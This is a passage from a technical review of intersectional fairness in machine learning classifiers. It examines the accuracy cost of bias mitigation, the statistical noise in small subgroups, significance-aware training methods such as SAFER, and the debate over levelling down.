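The stroke task also tested the models on a different population. The 8,777 development patients came from six states in 2018 and 2019, and the 2,383 test patients came from five other states in 2020 and 2021. Of the development patients, 7.1% had a stroke and 9% were Black, compared with 14.8% and 28% of the test patients. Weights and thresholds that equalize error rates among the development patients may not do so among the test patients. Souligne and colleagues did not test the methods without this shift, so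 it is unclear how much of the failure the shift explains.

Small numbers probably contributed as well, since the test set contains about 350 strokes, divided among the subgroups. The unmitigated decision tree had an equalized-odds gap of 100 points, which means that one subgroup had a rate of 0% and another 100%. Such extreme rates are unlikely in subgroups of several hundred patients, which suggests that some of the rates were calculated from very few people.

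A random forest with reweighting and balanced sampling reduced the gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points, while its AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.813. This was one of the best results among many runs, so luck may account for part of it. Another highlighted improvement is overstated. Souligne and colleagues report that reweighting and separate models for each subgroup lowered a support vector machine's gap by 36.2 points to 13.8, but their own baseline for that model is 17.4, so the reduction is 3.6 points.

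### Holding every method to the same limit

*ABCFair* sets a limit on unfairness and reports the best performance each method achieves within it, which avoids rewarding methods that do little to reduce unfairness. Its main experiment used US census records for 1.1 million people to predict who has public health insurance, with subgroups based on sex, age and race. The measure of unfairness is the largest relative difference between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate. A value of 0.5 means the most extreme subgroup's rate is either half or one and a half times the overall rate.

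In *ABCFair*, the results depended on whether the fairness constraint applied to scores or to decisions. For average scores, the unconstrained neural network had an AUROC of 81.2%. Its unfairness was 0.48 across intersectional groups, compared with 0.17 when each attribute was checked separately. One training penalty from the fairret package brought the intersectional figure below 0.20 with no loss of AUROC. The same team developed both fairret and *ABCFair*, so this result needs independent confirmation.

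For yes-or-no decisions, the same penalty could not bring intersectional unfairness below 0.75 at any strength tested. Only two of the ten methods met a limit of 0.50:

| Method | Accuracy, limit of 0.50 on each attribute | Accuracy, limit of 0.50 on all subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each group | 78.9% | 78.3% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 72.3% | 72.3% |

The unconstrained model was 78.8% accurate, so separate thresholds lowered accuracy by half a percentage point under the intersectional limit and not at all under the single-attribute limit. The thresholding method is Cruz and Hardt's, and this result extends their findings to intersectional subgroups, at least in a very large dataset. The accuracy of exponentiated gradient reduction stayed the same even at a limit of 1.00, so most of its shortfall probably came from how it trained the model rather than from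 the constraint.

A limit of 0.50 still allows one subgroup to have three times the positive rate of another, which is far outside the 80% rule. The half-point loss in accuracy therefore comes from removing only the most extreme differences, and a stricter limit would reduce accuracy further.

### Near-parity for ten subgroups of patients

In *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues (2025) came closer to full parity. They used the records of 376,357 members of a healthcare organisation in Ireland to predict who would give negative feedback. They divided the members by race, gender and age into ten subgroups, each with at least 9,217 records, so small samples were much less of a problem than in the stroke study.

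The original model gave Asian men aged 65 and over favourable predictions at 0.33 times the rate for white men of the same age. Exponentiated gradient reduction raised this ratio to 0.99 and brought all subgroups' ratios between 0.99 and 1.17. The average F1 fell to 93% of its original value, which Kennedy and colleagues describe as a minimal loss.

However, the original F1 was only about 0.27. The reported accuracy and recall imply that about one member in ten gave negative feedback, so a model that predicted negative feedback from everyone would have an F1 of about 0.19. The fall from 0.27 to 0.25 removed nearly a quarter of the original model's advantage over that baseline. AUROC fell from about 0.67 to 0.63, which removed between a fifth and a quarter of the model's advantage over random guessing (0.5).

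The fairness gaps and the performance scores may also have been calculated from different sets of predictions. The fairness figures imply that the original model gave a favourable prediction to about 28% of older Asian men. If nine in ten men in this subgroup were satisfied, the model's accuracy for them could not have exceeded about 38%, yet the reported figure is 75%. Kennedy and colleagues chose thresholds for each subgroup to maximise F1, so perhaps only the performance scores use those thresholds. In that case, the model could not achieve the reported F1 and the reported parity at the same time.

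As in the stroke study, combining methods did not reliably help. Altering the input features and then applying equalized-odds post-processing left the disparities mostly unchanged, and F1 for older Black men fell from 0.26 to 0.16.

### Images

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested six mitigation methods on models that classify the gender of a face, using three photograph collections and two kinds of neural network. Their groups combined race and age, where available, with features of the photograph such as lighting and image quality, so the groups are narrower than the usual intersectional subgroups. They measured fairness as overall accuracy minus accuracy in the worst group. The table shows three results for one network on UTKFace, a set of labelled face photographs.

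| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 65.9% | 26.4 points |
| Extra weight for small groups | 92.7% | 74.2% | 18.5 points |
| Group DRO | 89.4% | 72.7% | 16.7 points |

Group DRO, which trains the model to reduce the worst-performing group's loss, had the smallest difference. But giving extra weight to small groups produced higher accuracy both overall and in the worst group. Group DRO looks fairer only because its overall accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

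Across all 36 combinations of method, collection and network, overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points. Worst-group accuracy rose in 20 combinations, stayed the same in 6 and fell in 10. Aslam and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the worst groups appear to be tiny, since an accuracy of 65.9% matches 29 correct answers out of 44, and 74.2% matches 23 out of 31. Classifying one or two photographs differently could therefore reverse many of the worst-group results.

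Two studies of chest X-rays found improvements in fairness without an obvious loss of accuracy. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that mitigation reduced the equalized-odds gap between white, Asian and Black women from 2.3 to 1.0 points for a model that detects fluid around the lungs. The share of cases the model missed fell by about one point for white and Black women and rose by 0.3 points for Asian women. The initial gap was small, so this example does not show what closing a large gap would require.

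*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes a model first trained on synthetic X-rays, with no fairness constraint. AUROC rose in all eight subgroups defined by sex and age, on all four test datasets. On one dataset, the gap in missed diagnoses across sex and race fell from 26 to 21 points, which is still large, and the confidence intervals overlap. Better training data may therefore improve accuracy and reduce gaps between groups at the same time.

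The unconstrained model must also be trained well for the measured accuracy loss to be meaningful. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared a dozen methods on seven image datasets, using one attribute at a time. Most did not reliably beat an ordinary model with well-chosen training settings on fairness and accuracy together. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model during training) and its learning rate clearly affected both. Tuning some models more carefully than others can therefore distort the measured loss, as can giving them different amounts of computing time. Tan and colleagues also tested large models that take both images and text. These were more accurate on average but still performed unequally across groups, and larger versions were not much fairer.

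### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify people if a developer writes each record out as a sentence. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini with eight mitigation methods for ordinary models. Each of the six tasks, drawn from the Adult, COMPAS and Default datasets, had a single protected attribute, so the results do not measure an intersectional loss. The results do show how easily someone comparing methods can attribute a loss to fairness when it has another cause.

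The eight prompting methods differ in which 16 labelled examples they show the model before it makes a prediction. The table shows averages over the six tasks.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Gap in positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 73.0% | 23.7 points |
| Average of the eight methods | 68.7% | 14.8 points |
| Randomly chosen examples (one of the eight) | 68.4% | 16.5 points |

The accuracy loss of more than four points in the first two rows seems to come from showing the model examples at all, rather than from choosing them for fairness. Choosing examples at random lowered accuracy just as much and also achieved most of the reduction in the gap. For the ordinary models, mitigation cut the average gap from about 15 to 8 points and lowered F1 by about half a point.

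Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, partly because their test sets had equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. When Li and colleagues switched from such a test set to one with Adult's natural proportions, the gap in positive rates was 138% larger on average. They also tried four stronger language models on Adult, including GPT-5, and ordinary models with mitigation were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. More capable language models released since then may do better.

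### The measured losses in one table

The table lists the main results for intersectional groups in classification, including some from studies in which researchers tested their own method. Changes in accuracy and F1 are in percentage points.

| Study and method | Data | Fairness measure | Change in unfairness | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues, learner and auditor | Communities and Crime, training data | Size-weighted false-positive rates | 0.026 → below 0.005 | Accuracy −4 |
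| Foulds and colleagues, strictest penalty | Adult | Differential fairness (ε) | 2.12 → 1.60 | Accuracy −2.8, F1 −13.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, three most reliable methods | Five tabular datasets | Gap in positive rates | Down 20% to 29% | Accuracy −0.1 to −0.3, F1 +0.2 to −2.1 |
| FairHOME | Six tabular datasets | Gap in positive rates | 19.5 → 11.6 points | Accuracy −0.3, F1 −1.1 |
| *ABCFair*, separate thresholds | Public health insurance | Largest relative difference in positive rates | Held to 0.50 | Accuracy −0.5 |
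| Kennedy and colleagues, exponentiated gradient | Irish healthcare members | Lowest ratio of favourable rates | 0.33 → 0.99 | F1 −2, AUROC 0.67 → 0.63 |
| *MIFair*, moderate penalty | Adult | Summed deviations in positive rates | 1.10 → 0.61 | Accuracy −1.2 |
| Souligne and colleagues, average of single methods | Stroke patients | Equalized-odds gap | Up 7.2 points | Accuracy −1.5, AUROC −0.011 |
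| Aslam and colleagues, extra weight for small groups | UTKFace | Overall minus worst-group accuracy | 26.4 → 18.5 points | Accuracy +0.4 |

The fairness measures in the table differ, so readers cannot use it to rank the methods. Even so, reweighting, MAAT, FairMask and FairHOME all lost less than half a point of accuracy on tabular data and left more than half of the fairness gap in place.

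## Avoiding losses caused by noise in small subgroups

The smaller a subgroup is, the more its measured rates depend on who happens to be in the data. A developer can therefore measure a large gap between subgroups that the model treats equally, and lose accuracy by trying to close it. Subgroups shrink quickly as attributes are added. In an example from Himmelreich and colleagues, three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 subgroups, so a dataset of 26,000 people would have an average of only ten in each.

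### How large a gap can arise by chance

Suppose a model finds 60% of the truly positive people in every subgroup. The rate measured in a sample will typically miss the true rate p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model finds 60% of the truly positive people in a subgroup, the standard error of the measured rate depends on how many truly positive people are in the sample, not on the size of the subgroup. With 1,000 positive cases, the standard error is √(0.24 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, and the measured rate will fall between 57% and 63% about 95% of the time. With 100 cases, the standard error is 4.9 points and the range is 50% to 70%. With 5 cases, the standard error is 22 points, and the model would find all five people 8% of the time and at most one of them 9% of the time.

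The fairness gap magnifies this noise because it compares the subgroups with the highest and lowest measured rates. The gap is positive unless all measured rates are identical, so its average is above zero even when the model treats all subgroups equally. The table shows the average gap when the true rate is 60% in every subgroup.

| Positive cases per subgroup | Standard error | Average gap, 2 subgroups | Average gap, 20 subgroups |
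|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 6 points | 18 points |
| 5 | 22 points | 24 points | 77 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every common summary of group differences that they examined. They warn that a developer who acts on an inflated figure may retrain the model with fairness constraints and needlessly make it worse for every group.

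For one summary, the variance of the subgroup rates, they give the exact size of the bias:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Suppose the measured rates of 20 subgroups, each with 100 positive cases, have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.9. Subtracting the noise variance leaves √(5.5² − 4.9²), or about 2.5 points, of real variation. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the same data many times, adds its own noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract that too. On the Adult dataset, the usual measures showed statistically significant disparities, but the corrected measure did not.

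### Testing whether a gap is real

A fixed limit on the gap in positive prediction rates, such as 10 percentage points, applies equally to a subgroup of 10 people and one of 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces this limit with a statistical test that compares each subgroup's rate with everyone else's. The test uses the numbers of people accepted and refused inside and outside the subgroup.

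If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which divides the difference in rates by its standard error. A result beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. If any count is lower, they use a Bayesian test, which starts from a neutral assumption about the four shares, updates it with the counts and draws many plausible sets of shares. The difference is significant if the middle 95% of the resulting differences excludes zero. They need the second test because the standard error formula is unreliable in small samples. If a model finds all five positive people in a subgroup, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though five people are too few to establish the rate with certainty.

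Some subgroups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. When a model refuses half the population, a subgroup of ten needs at least nine refusals to count as disadvantaged. When it refuses 90% of the population, a subgroup needs at least 35 members to count as disadvantaged, even if the model refuses all of them.

Ferrara and colleagues audited models trained on 20 random splits of COMPAS. One small subgroup would have violated a 10-point limit in about half of the splits, but their test consistently found no violation. On Adult, one large subgroup stayed within the limit even though its disparity was statistically significant. They also found that no single limit on size-weighted unfairness could separate the significant disparities from the rest.

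Testing many subgroups also produces false positives. At the 5% level, an audit of 220 equally treated subgroups would flag about 11 by chance, so the auditor needs a stricter standard for each test.

Himmelreich and colleagues ask instead whether the model performs well enough for every subgroup. Their "optimist" assumes it does until the data show otherwise and uses the upper end of each subgroup's interval, while their "pessimist" assumes the opposite and uses the lower end. Both judge the model by the subgroup with the lowest value. For a measured rate of 60%, the upper and lower ends are 63% and 57% with 1,000 cases, but 96% and 24% with 5.

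The choice between the two standards determines who bears the burden of proof when data are scarce. Under the optimist's standard, a developer can benefit from not collecting data that might reveal a problem. In tests on 18 datasets, however, both scores tended to rise as the training data grew, so this incentive did not appear in practice. A model can fail the pessimist's standard because of a handful of people. In one dataset, the simple interval for a subgroup with a single member had a lower accuracy limit of −11%. Accuracy cannot be negative, so this interval is unsuitable for groups that small.

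### Fairness overfitting

A training method that treats every measured gap as real can remove gaps from the training data without making the model fairer. Suppose a model finds 60% of positive people in every subgroup overall, but one subgroup has only five positive people in the training data and the model finds just one of them. A fairness penalty will push the model to find two more. If it does this by memorising quirks of those two people, nothing improves for new members of the subgroup. If it raises the scores of everyone in the subgroup, new members will have a higher true-positive rate than other people, which creates a real gap. In both cases, the model loses some predictive performance to correct a gap that arose by chance.

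Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measure fairness overfitting as unfairness on new data minus unfairness on the training data. They trained neural networks on COMPAS with gender as the only protected attribute. Fairness overfitting occurred with ordinary training and with all three fairness penalties they tested, especially when there were few training records. In some cases, adding a penalty doubled it. These results involve only two groups, so they probably understate the problem for dozens of small subgroups.

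Laakom and colleagues also derived an upper limit on fairness overfitting. It grows with how much the trained model depends on the particular training records, and with

1 / (n₀ + 2) + 1 / (n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. For 1,000 people split evenly, this sum is 0.004. If one group has 990 people and the other 10, it is 0.084, or 21 times as large. The formula limits the error but does not predict it.

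An obvious precaution is to check the constraint on records that the model did not train on. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) proposed using a separate validation set for this. But *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that optimising fairness on held-out data did not produce fair results on the test set, partly because the networks overfitted the held-out data too. Some constraints made the networks less fair on new data than ordinary training did.

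### SAFER and the significant excess

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces SAFER (Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer), a training method that tries to penalise only the disparities that the data support. A team at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo developed the method, which builds on the size-adaptive test by Ferrara and colleagues.

The team defines a subgroup's "significant excess" as the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval for its disparity, or as zero if the interval includes zero. If a subgroup's true-positive rate is 15 points below everyone else's and the interval runs from −25 to −5, the excess is 5 points. If the interval runs from −35 to +5, the excess is zero. Averaging the excess over all subgroups gives one figure for the model, which, unlike a yes-or-no test, also reflects how large the disparities supported by the data are.

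SAFER's penalty follows the same idea. Leaving out some smoothing, the penalty for each subgroup is

max(0, |disparity| − 1.96 × standard error)

The penalty applies only to the part of a disparity that exceeds the amount subtracted. With the standard errors from the first table, that amount is 43 points for a subgroup with 5 positive cases, so a disparity of 15 points would incur no penalty. With 100 positive cases, the amount is about 10 points, and the penalty would apply to the remaining 5. With 1,000, it would apply to 12 of the 15 points.

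Three further details make this work in training:

- SAFER uses a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no decisions instead of average probabilities, which can be equal across subgroups when the decisions are not.
- It derives the standard error from a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well one shared rate and two separate rates explain the data. This avoids the false certainty of the usual formula in tiny subgroups. Each training step also treats the gate as fixed, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by making the evidence look weaker.
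- A small extra penalty has no gate. It keeps reducing disparities that are close to the gate, where the main penalty becomes weak.

The team proved that if every disparity is well below its gate, the main penalty barely changes the unconstrained model. Only the small ungated penalty can then move the model away from its best predictions.

### What SAFER achieved on five datasets

The main experiments used equal opportunity and compared SAFER with an ordinary penalty on squared disparities. The table shows the lowest log loss each method reached after reducing the average significant excess by about half.

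| Dataset | Training records | Subgroups | Positive records per subgroup | SAFER | Ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,522 | 228 | 4.9 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 35.5 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 500 | 32 | 10.9 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Default | 15,000 | 285 | 11.6 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| Public health insurance | 25,000 | 71 | 103.5 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

The fourth column divides the number of positive records by the number of subgroups. This understates the average per subgroup because it counts each person once, while the subgroups overlap and include broad groups such as all women. Each person in Adult belongs to 15 subgroups, so the true average is nearer 74 positive records. The narrowest subgroups are still tiny, and about 40 of the 269 possible combinations had fewer than two training records.

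SAFER had the lowest log loss on all five datasets, but its advantage was large only on Adult. On that dataset, the unconstrained model's log loss was about 0.334 in a smaller set of runs, so SAFER added about 0.05 and the ordinary penalty about 0.08. Predicting the average probability for everyone would give a log loss of 0.56, so even SAFER lost about a fifth of the unconstrained model's advantage over that guess. On COMPAS, the ordinary penalty also narrowly missed the fairness target.

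The comparison favours SAFER because the target counts only statistically supported disparities, which SAFER is designed to reduce. It ignores any reduction the ordinary penalty makes in other disparities, some of which may be real. The ordinary penalty also uses average probabilities, whereas SAFER uses a smooth approximation of decisions, so the ordinary penalty's higher loss need not come from responding to noise. Removing the approximation from SAFER raised log loss on Adult from 0.43 to 0.57 at a similar, very low level of unfairness. Removing the gate made no difference on COMPAS, and on Adult it lowered performance only at higher penalty weights.

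The gate mattered most on German Credit, where an audit of the unconstrained model found an average of only 0.3 significant violations among 31 subgroups. With the gate, log loss stayed near 0.53 up to a penalty weight of 20. Without it, log loss rose to 0.60 at a weight of 5 and 0.69 at 20, about the same as giving everyone a probability of 50%. The comparison is uneven because removing the gate also makes the penalty stronger at any given weight. But there was almost no statistically supported unfairness to remove, so the extra loss brought no improvement in fairness that the audit could detect.

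The team also built an artificial dataset with known disparities. In ten subgroups with no true disparity, the unconstrained model had an average measured gap of 4.8 points on test data. In twelve others, with about six positive training cases each, the true gap was 15 points. The table shows how much each method reduced the measured gap in those twelve, at similar levels of log loss.

| Method | Reduction on training data | Reduction on test data |
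|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty | 9.0 points | 3.7 points |
| SAFER | 9.8 points | 7.1 points |

On new people, the ordinary penalty lost more than half of its improvement, while SAFER lost about a quarter. This is the most direct evidence that SAFER reduces fairness overfitting, but it comes from ten runs on synthetic data. The differences in significant excess between the methods were not statistically significant.

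SAFER's main weakness is that a real disparity in a small subgroup may never pass its gate, and the method then does little to correct it. In another test with a true gap of 15 points, the evidence passed the gate for only 9% of subgroups with 5 positive cases, 52% of those with 30 and 95% of those with 120. The team therefore recommends treating a disparity that does not pass as unresolved, not as evidence of fairness. Developers should report the raw gap, its interval, the number of cases and the smallest gap the data could have revealed. Where they suspect harm in a subgroup too small to test, they should examine how the decision works, including which features it uses and how a protected attribute could affect the outcome.

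### Which groups to train on

A developer can use different groups for training and for checking the result. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, 2022) tested different groupings with five fairness methods and an ordinary neural network on 2018 California census data. They ran each experiment five times.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with Asian and Pacific Islander people as a single group, as two groups, or as more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. For every model, they measured the gap in true-positive rates across the most detailed groups, using predicted probabilities instead of decisions. Training on the most detailed groups did not always give the smallest gap. For predicting long commutes, the learner-auditor algorithm trained with two groups left the smallest gap, 3 points. Wang and colleagues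 suggest that models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one.

Wang and colleagues found no general rule for how to group people recorded as "Other" race either. When predicting employment, keeping them as a separate group often gave the most accurate predictions for them. When predicting income, some methods did better after each of them was moved to the racial group of the most similar person in the data. The researchers advise great caution with such reassignment, which could, for example, place a non-binary person in a gender category they reject. They recommend using experiments and knowledge of the context to choose the groups for training, but measuring fairness for the most detailed groups available and reporting error bars and results for the broader groups too.

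Another way to handle a small subgroup is to learn from groups that share one of its attributes. Wang and colleagues trained each model on a single group, using the same number of people each time, and tested every model on Black women. The table shows the AUROC as a percentage, with margins of error of 1 to 2 points.

| Task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
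| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health insurance | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Travel time | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, data from any group worked about equally well. For health insurance, a mix of data from white women and Black men was nearly as useful as data that included Black women. For travel time, replacing some of that mix with data from Black women still improved the predictions, which suggests a pattern specific to them. The results are noisy, but they show that borrowing data from other groups can work for one task and fail for another on the same population.

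Repeated runs can also help show whether a remaining gap is noise. On the income task, the learner-auditor algorithm reduced the gap among Black men, Black women, white men and white women from 13.9 to 6.7 points. But in all five runs, the group with the lowest base rate still had the lowest true-positive rate, and the group with the highest base rate had the highest. Noise would be unlikely to produce the same order each time, although the runs used the same census records and so were not fully independent.

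### What each remedy gives up

Merging subgroups makes the estimated rates more precise but can hide the disparity an intersectional check is meant to find. If two subgroups have 50 positive cases each and true-positive rates of 70% and 50%, each rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Merging them gives a rate of 60% with a standard error of 4.9 points, but hides the 20-point difference between them.

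Pooling keeps the subgroups separate and moves each uncertain rate towards the overall rate. A common formula gives the subgroup's own rate a weight of

true variance / (true variance + squared standard error)

Suppose true subgroup rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one subgroup has a measured rate of 20%. With 5 positive cases, its own rate gets a weight of 17%, and the pooled estimate is 53%. With 100 cases, the weight is 81% and the estimate is 28%. Pooling usually reduces the average error, but when the model does treat a small subgroup badly, pooling makes that subgroup's rate look closer to the average than it is.

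Intervals and significance tests avoid this distortion, but they are often inconclusive. The developer must then decide whether to act on weak evidence and risk reducing accuracy for no benefit, or do nothing and risk leaving a real harm in place.

Collecting more data is the only remedy that reduces the uncertainty without assuming that subgroups are alike, but it is expensive because halving the standard error requires four times as many cases. To estimate a true-positive rate of 60% to within 5 points, a developer needs about 370 positive cases. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the population and a quarter of its members are truly positive, a random sample would need about 148,000 people. Recruiting only from the subgroup would take about 1,480, but the developer would have to ask people for sensitive information and wait for their true outcomes.

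The size-weighted fairness measure can discourage developers from adding records from small subgroups. Adding records from one subgroup increases its share of the data, which raises its measured unfairness unless the model improves enough to compensate. When Himmelreich and colleagues gradually added records from small subgroups in the Adult data, the measured unfairness rose for each of these subgroups. A developer who oversamples a subgroup should therefore calculate its weight from its share of the real population, not of the enlarged dataset.

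## Checking which groups bear the loss

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in each subgroup, weighted by subgroup size. If a subgroup with 2% of the people loses 20 percentage points of accuracy, the overall figure falls by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. It does not fall if accuracy for everyone else rises by 0.41 points.

More attributes make such losses easier to miss. Four two-valued attributes produce 16 subgroups. If these are equally large, the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups together contain an eighth of the population. The fairness gap depends only on these two subgroups, so a method can shrink it by harming people in one or both of them, with little effect on overall accuracy, which depends mostly on everyone else.

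### When a fairness score favours the worse model

Levelling down narrows a gap by making better-treated groups worse off without helping the others. In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) use the true-positive rates of two models to show that differential fairness, which compares subgroup rates by their ratio, can favour levelling down.

| | Worst-treated group | Best-treated group | Differential fairness (ε) |
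|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 60% | 0.18 |
| Model 2 | 65% | 95% | 0.38 |

Model 2 is better for both groups but counts as less fair because its ε is higher. The fairness gap has the same flaw, since it is 10 points for model 1 and 30 points for model 2.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a score that also takes account of how well the worst-treated group does:

unfairness = α × (1 − worst rate) + (1 − α) × relative term

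The parameter α (alpha) sets the weight on the worst-treated group's rate, from 0, where only the comparison between groups counts, to 1, where only that rate counts. They recommend 0.75 when errors harm some groups more than others, 0.25 when the law requires similar outcomes, and 0.5 otherwise.

The problem with the printed formula for the relative term, (1 − best rate) / (1 − worst rate), is that it usually shrinks as the groups move apart. It gives 0.80 for model 1 and 0.14 for model 2, and it would give zero for a model that was perfect for one group, however badly it performed for the others. The paper also states that the ranking of the two models changes at an α of 0.81, which is true only if the relative term is 1 minus this ratio. With that correction, model 1 still gets the better score at the recommended α values of 0.5 and 0.75, even though it is worse for everyone.

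The paper's reported scores appear to use the printed formula, so the subgroup rates are more reliable evidence. The benchmark covered 32,362 tweets labelled for hate speech, 202,599 CelebA photographs, and 8,502 written survey responses used to predict numeracy and anxiety. Each dataset had four protected attributes. For CelebA, where the task was to detect smiles, these were annotators' labels for sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin.

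Maheshwari and colleagues compared an unconstrained neural network with four mitigation methods and averaged the results over five runs. Adversarial training and INLP try to remove information about protected attributes, FairGrad adjusts the weight of each group, and Fair MixUp trains on blends of examples from different groups. The table shows false-positive rates on CelebA. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates.

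| Method | Balanced accuracy | Lowest subgroup rate | Highest subgroup rate | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 81% | 8% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Adversarial training | 80% | 7% | 32% | 0.31 |
| FairGrad | 77% | 14% | 39% | 0.34 |
| INLP | 80% | 9% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Fair MixUp | 80% | 8% | 37% | 0.38 |

FairGrad made both the best-treated and the worst-treated subgroup worse off, yet its ε improved slightly. The four tasks give 32 comparisons with the unconstrained model, counting true-positive and false-positive rates separately. The worst-treated subgroup did better in 17, worse in 14 and the same in one. The best-treated and worst-treated subgroups both did worse in 10, and ε still improved in two of those. Many of the differences are within the variation between runs. The results are good evidence that the methods brought no consistent improvement, but weaker evidence that differential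 fairness often conceals harm.

The paper also defines levelling down broadly, counting any method that leaves either the best-treated or the worst-treated subgroup worse off than under the unconstrained model. This includes INLP on CelebA, where the best-treated subgroup lost one point and the worst-treated gained two.

The overall score can rise while results worsen for both the worst-treated and best-treated subgroups. On the numeracy task, Fair MixUp raised balanced accuracy from 68% to 70%, but the true-positive rate fell from 61% to 54% in the worst-treated subgroup and from 87% to 81% in the best-treated one.

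Adding attributes also reduced the benefit of mitigation. On CelebA, the best method improved the worst-treated group's result by 26 points with one protected attribute and by 3 points with four. With four attributes, only adversarial training beat the unconstrained model. The worst-treated group's results got worse under every method, including ordinary training, as the number of attributes grew. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute that decline to fewer training examples per subgroup.

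### The argument against equalizing by harm

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, discuss a hypothetical model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it finds 60% of cases among Black patients and 80% among white patients. A hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients, which raises their rate to 70% but also causes more false alarms, and decides that it cannot accept any further increase in false alarms. It could still close the gap by raising the threshold for white patients until their rate is also 70%. The model would then miss another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, without finding any more cases among Black patients.

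The argument against this second step has five premises:

1. Common fairness measures record the difference between groups, but not how well the model serves each one.
2. A developer who maximises accuracy under such a measure will usually close the gap from both sides, because changing uncertain decisions in both groups loses the least accuracy.
3. In uses such as cancer screening, a higher detection rate is valuable in itself, so lowering it harms people.
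4. Lowering one group's rate is not necessary for raising the other's, so the harm directly benefits nobody.
5. A harm that directly benefits nobody needs a better justification than equal numbers, and developers rarely give one.

Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that developers should usually reject levelling down and set a minimum rate for every group instead.

The second premise affects any estimate of the accuracy loss. In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 60% and 40%, the best thresholds brought both acceptance rates to 50% and lost 1.25 points of accuracy. Keeping the first group's rate at 62.5% and raising the second group's to match requires lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 and loses 2.5 points. A reported loss may therefore be small partly because the method took favourable decisions away from one group.

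Defenders of equality can reject the fifth premise. Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, so removing it makes a situation better in one respect even if nobody gains. Their critics reply that an outcome cannot be better if it is better for no one.

Another defence of levelling down is that the better-off group did not earn its advantage. Some US colleges have spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's and could not afford to spend that much on every team, so equality may require cutting the men's budget. Levelling down can also be a form of protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry.

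Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such aims can justify levelling down, but argue that fairness methods in machine learning rarely serve them. They also describe how Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them, a decision the US Supreme Court upheld in 1971. The closure left Black and white residents with the same access to public pools, but it still expressed contempt for Black residents.

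The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. If a lender can make only a fixed number of loans, or a hospital can do only a fixed number of scans, refusing people in one group leaves more for people in another, so someone does benefit. The argument is strongest where no such limit exists.

A minimum rate removes the incentive to level down, because lowering a group's rate never helps to meet it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* likewise combines equality with a baseline for each group. When Mittelstadt and colleagues raised the minimum acceptance rate on the Adult dataset, women's rate rose until it reached men's, and then both rose together. At any level of equality, using a minimum rate typically lost more accuracy than using an ordinary fairness constraint. They reported these results on training data, so the accuracy loss on new people could differ.

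### Who gains and loses on tabular data

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight mitigation methods on 44 tasks from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, MEPS and a bank marketing dataset. Twelve of the tasks had two protected attributes, and seven of the methods could handle both, giving 84 combinations of task and method. The researchers ranked the four subgroups in each task from most to least privileged by their share of favourable labels. The table shows the number of combinations in which a subgroup's rate changed significantly over 20 runs.

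| Subgroup | Positive rate rose | Positive rate fell | True-positive rate rose | True-positive rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most privileged | 15 | 41 | 16 | 39 |
| Second | 23 | 25 | 19 | 23 |
| Third | 38 | 12 | 35 | 12 |
| Least privileged | 57 | 4 | 43 | 4 |

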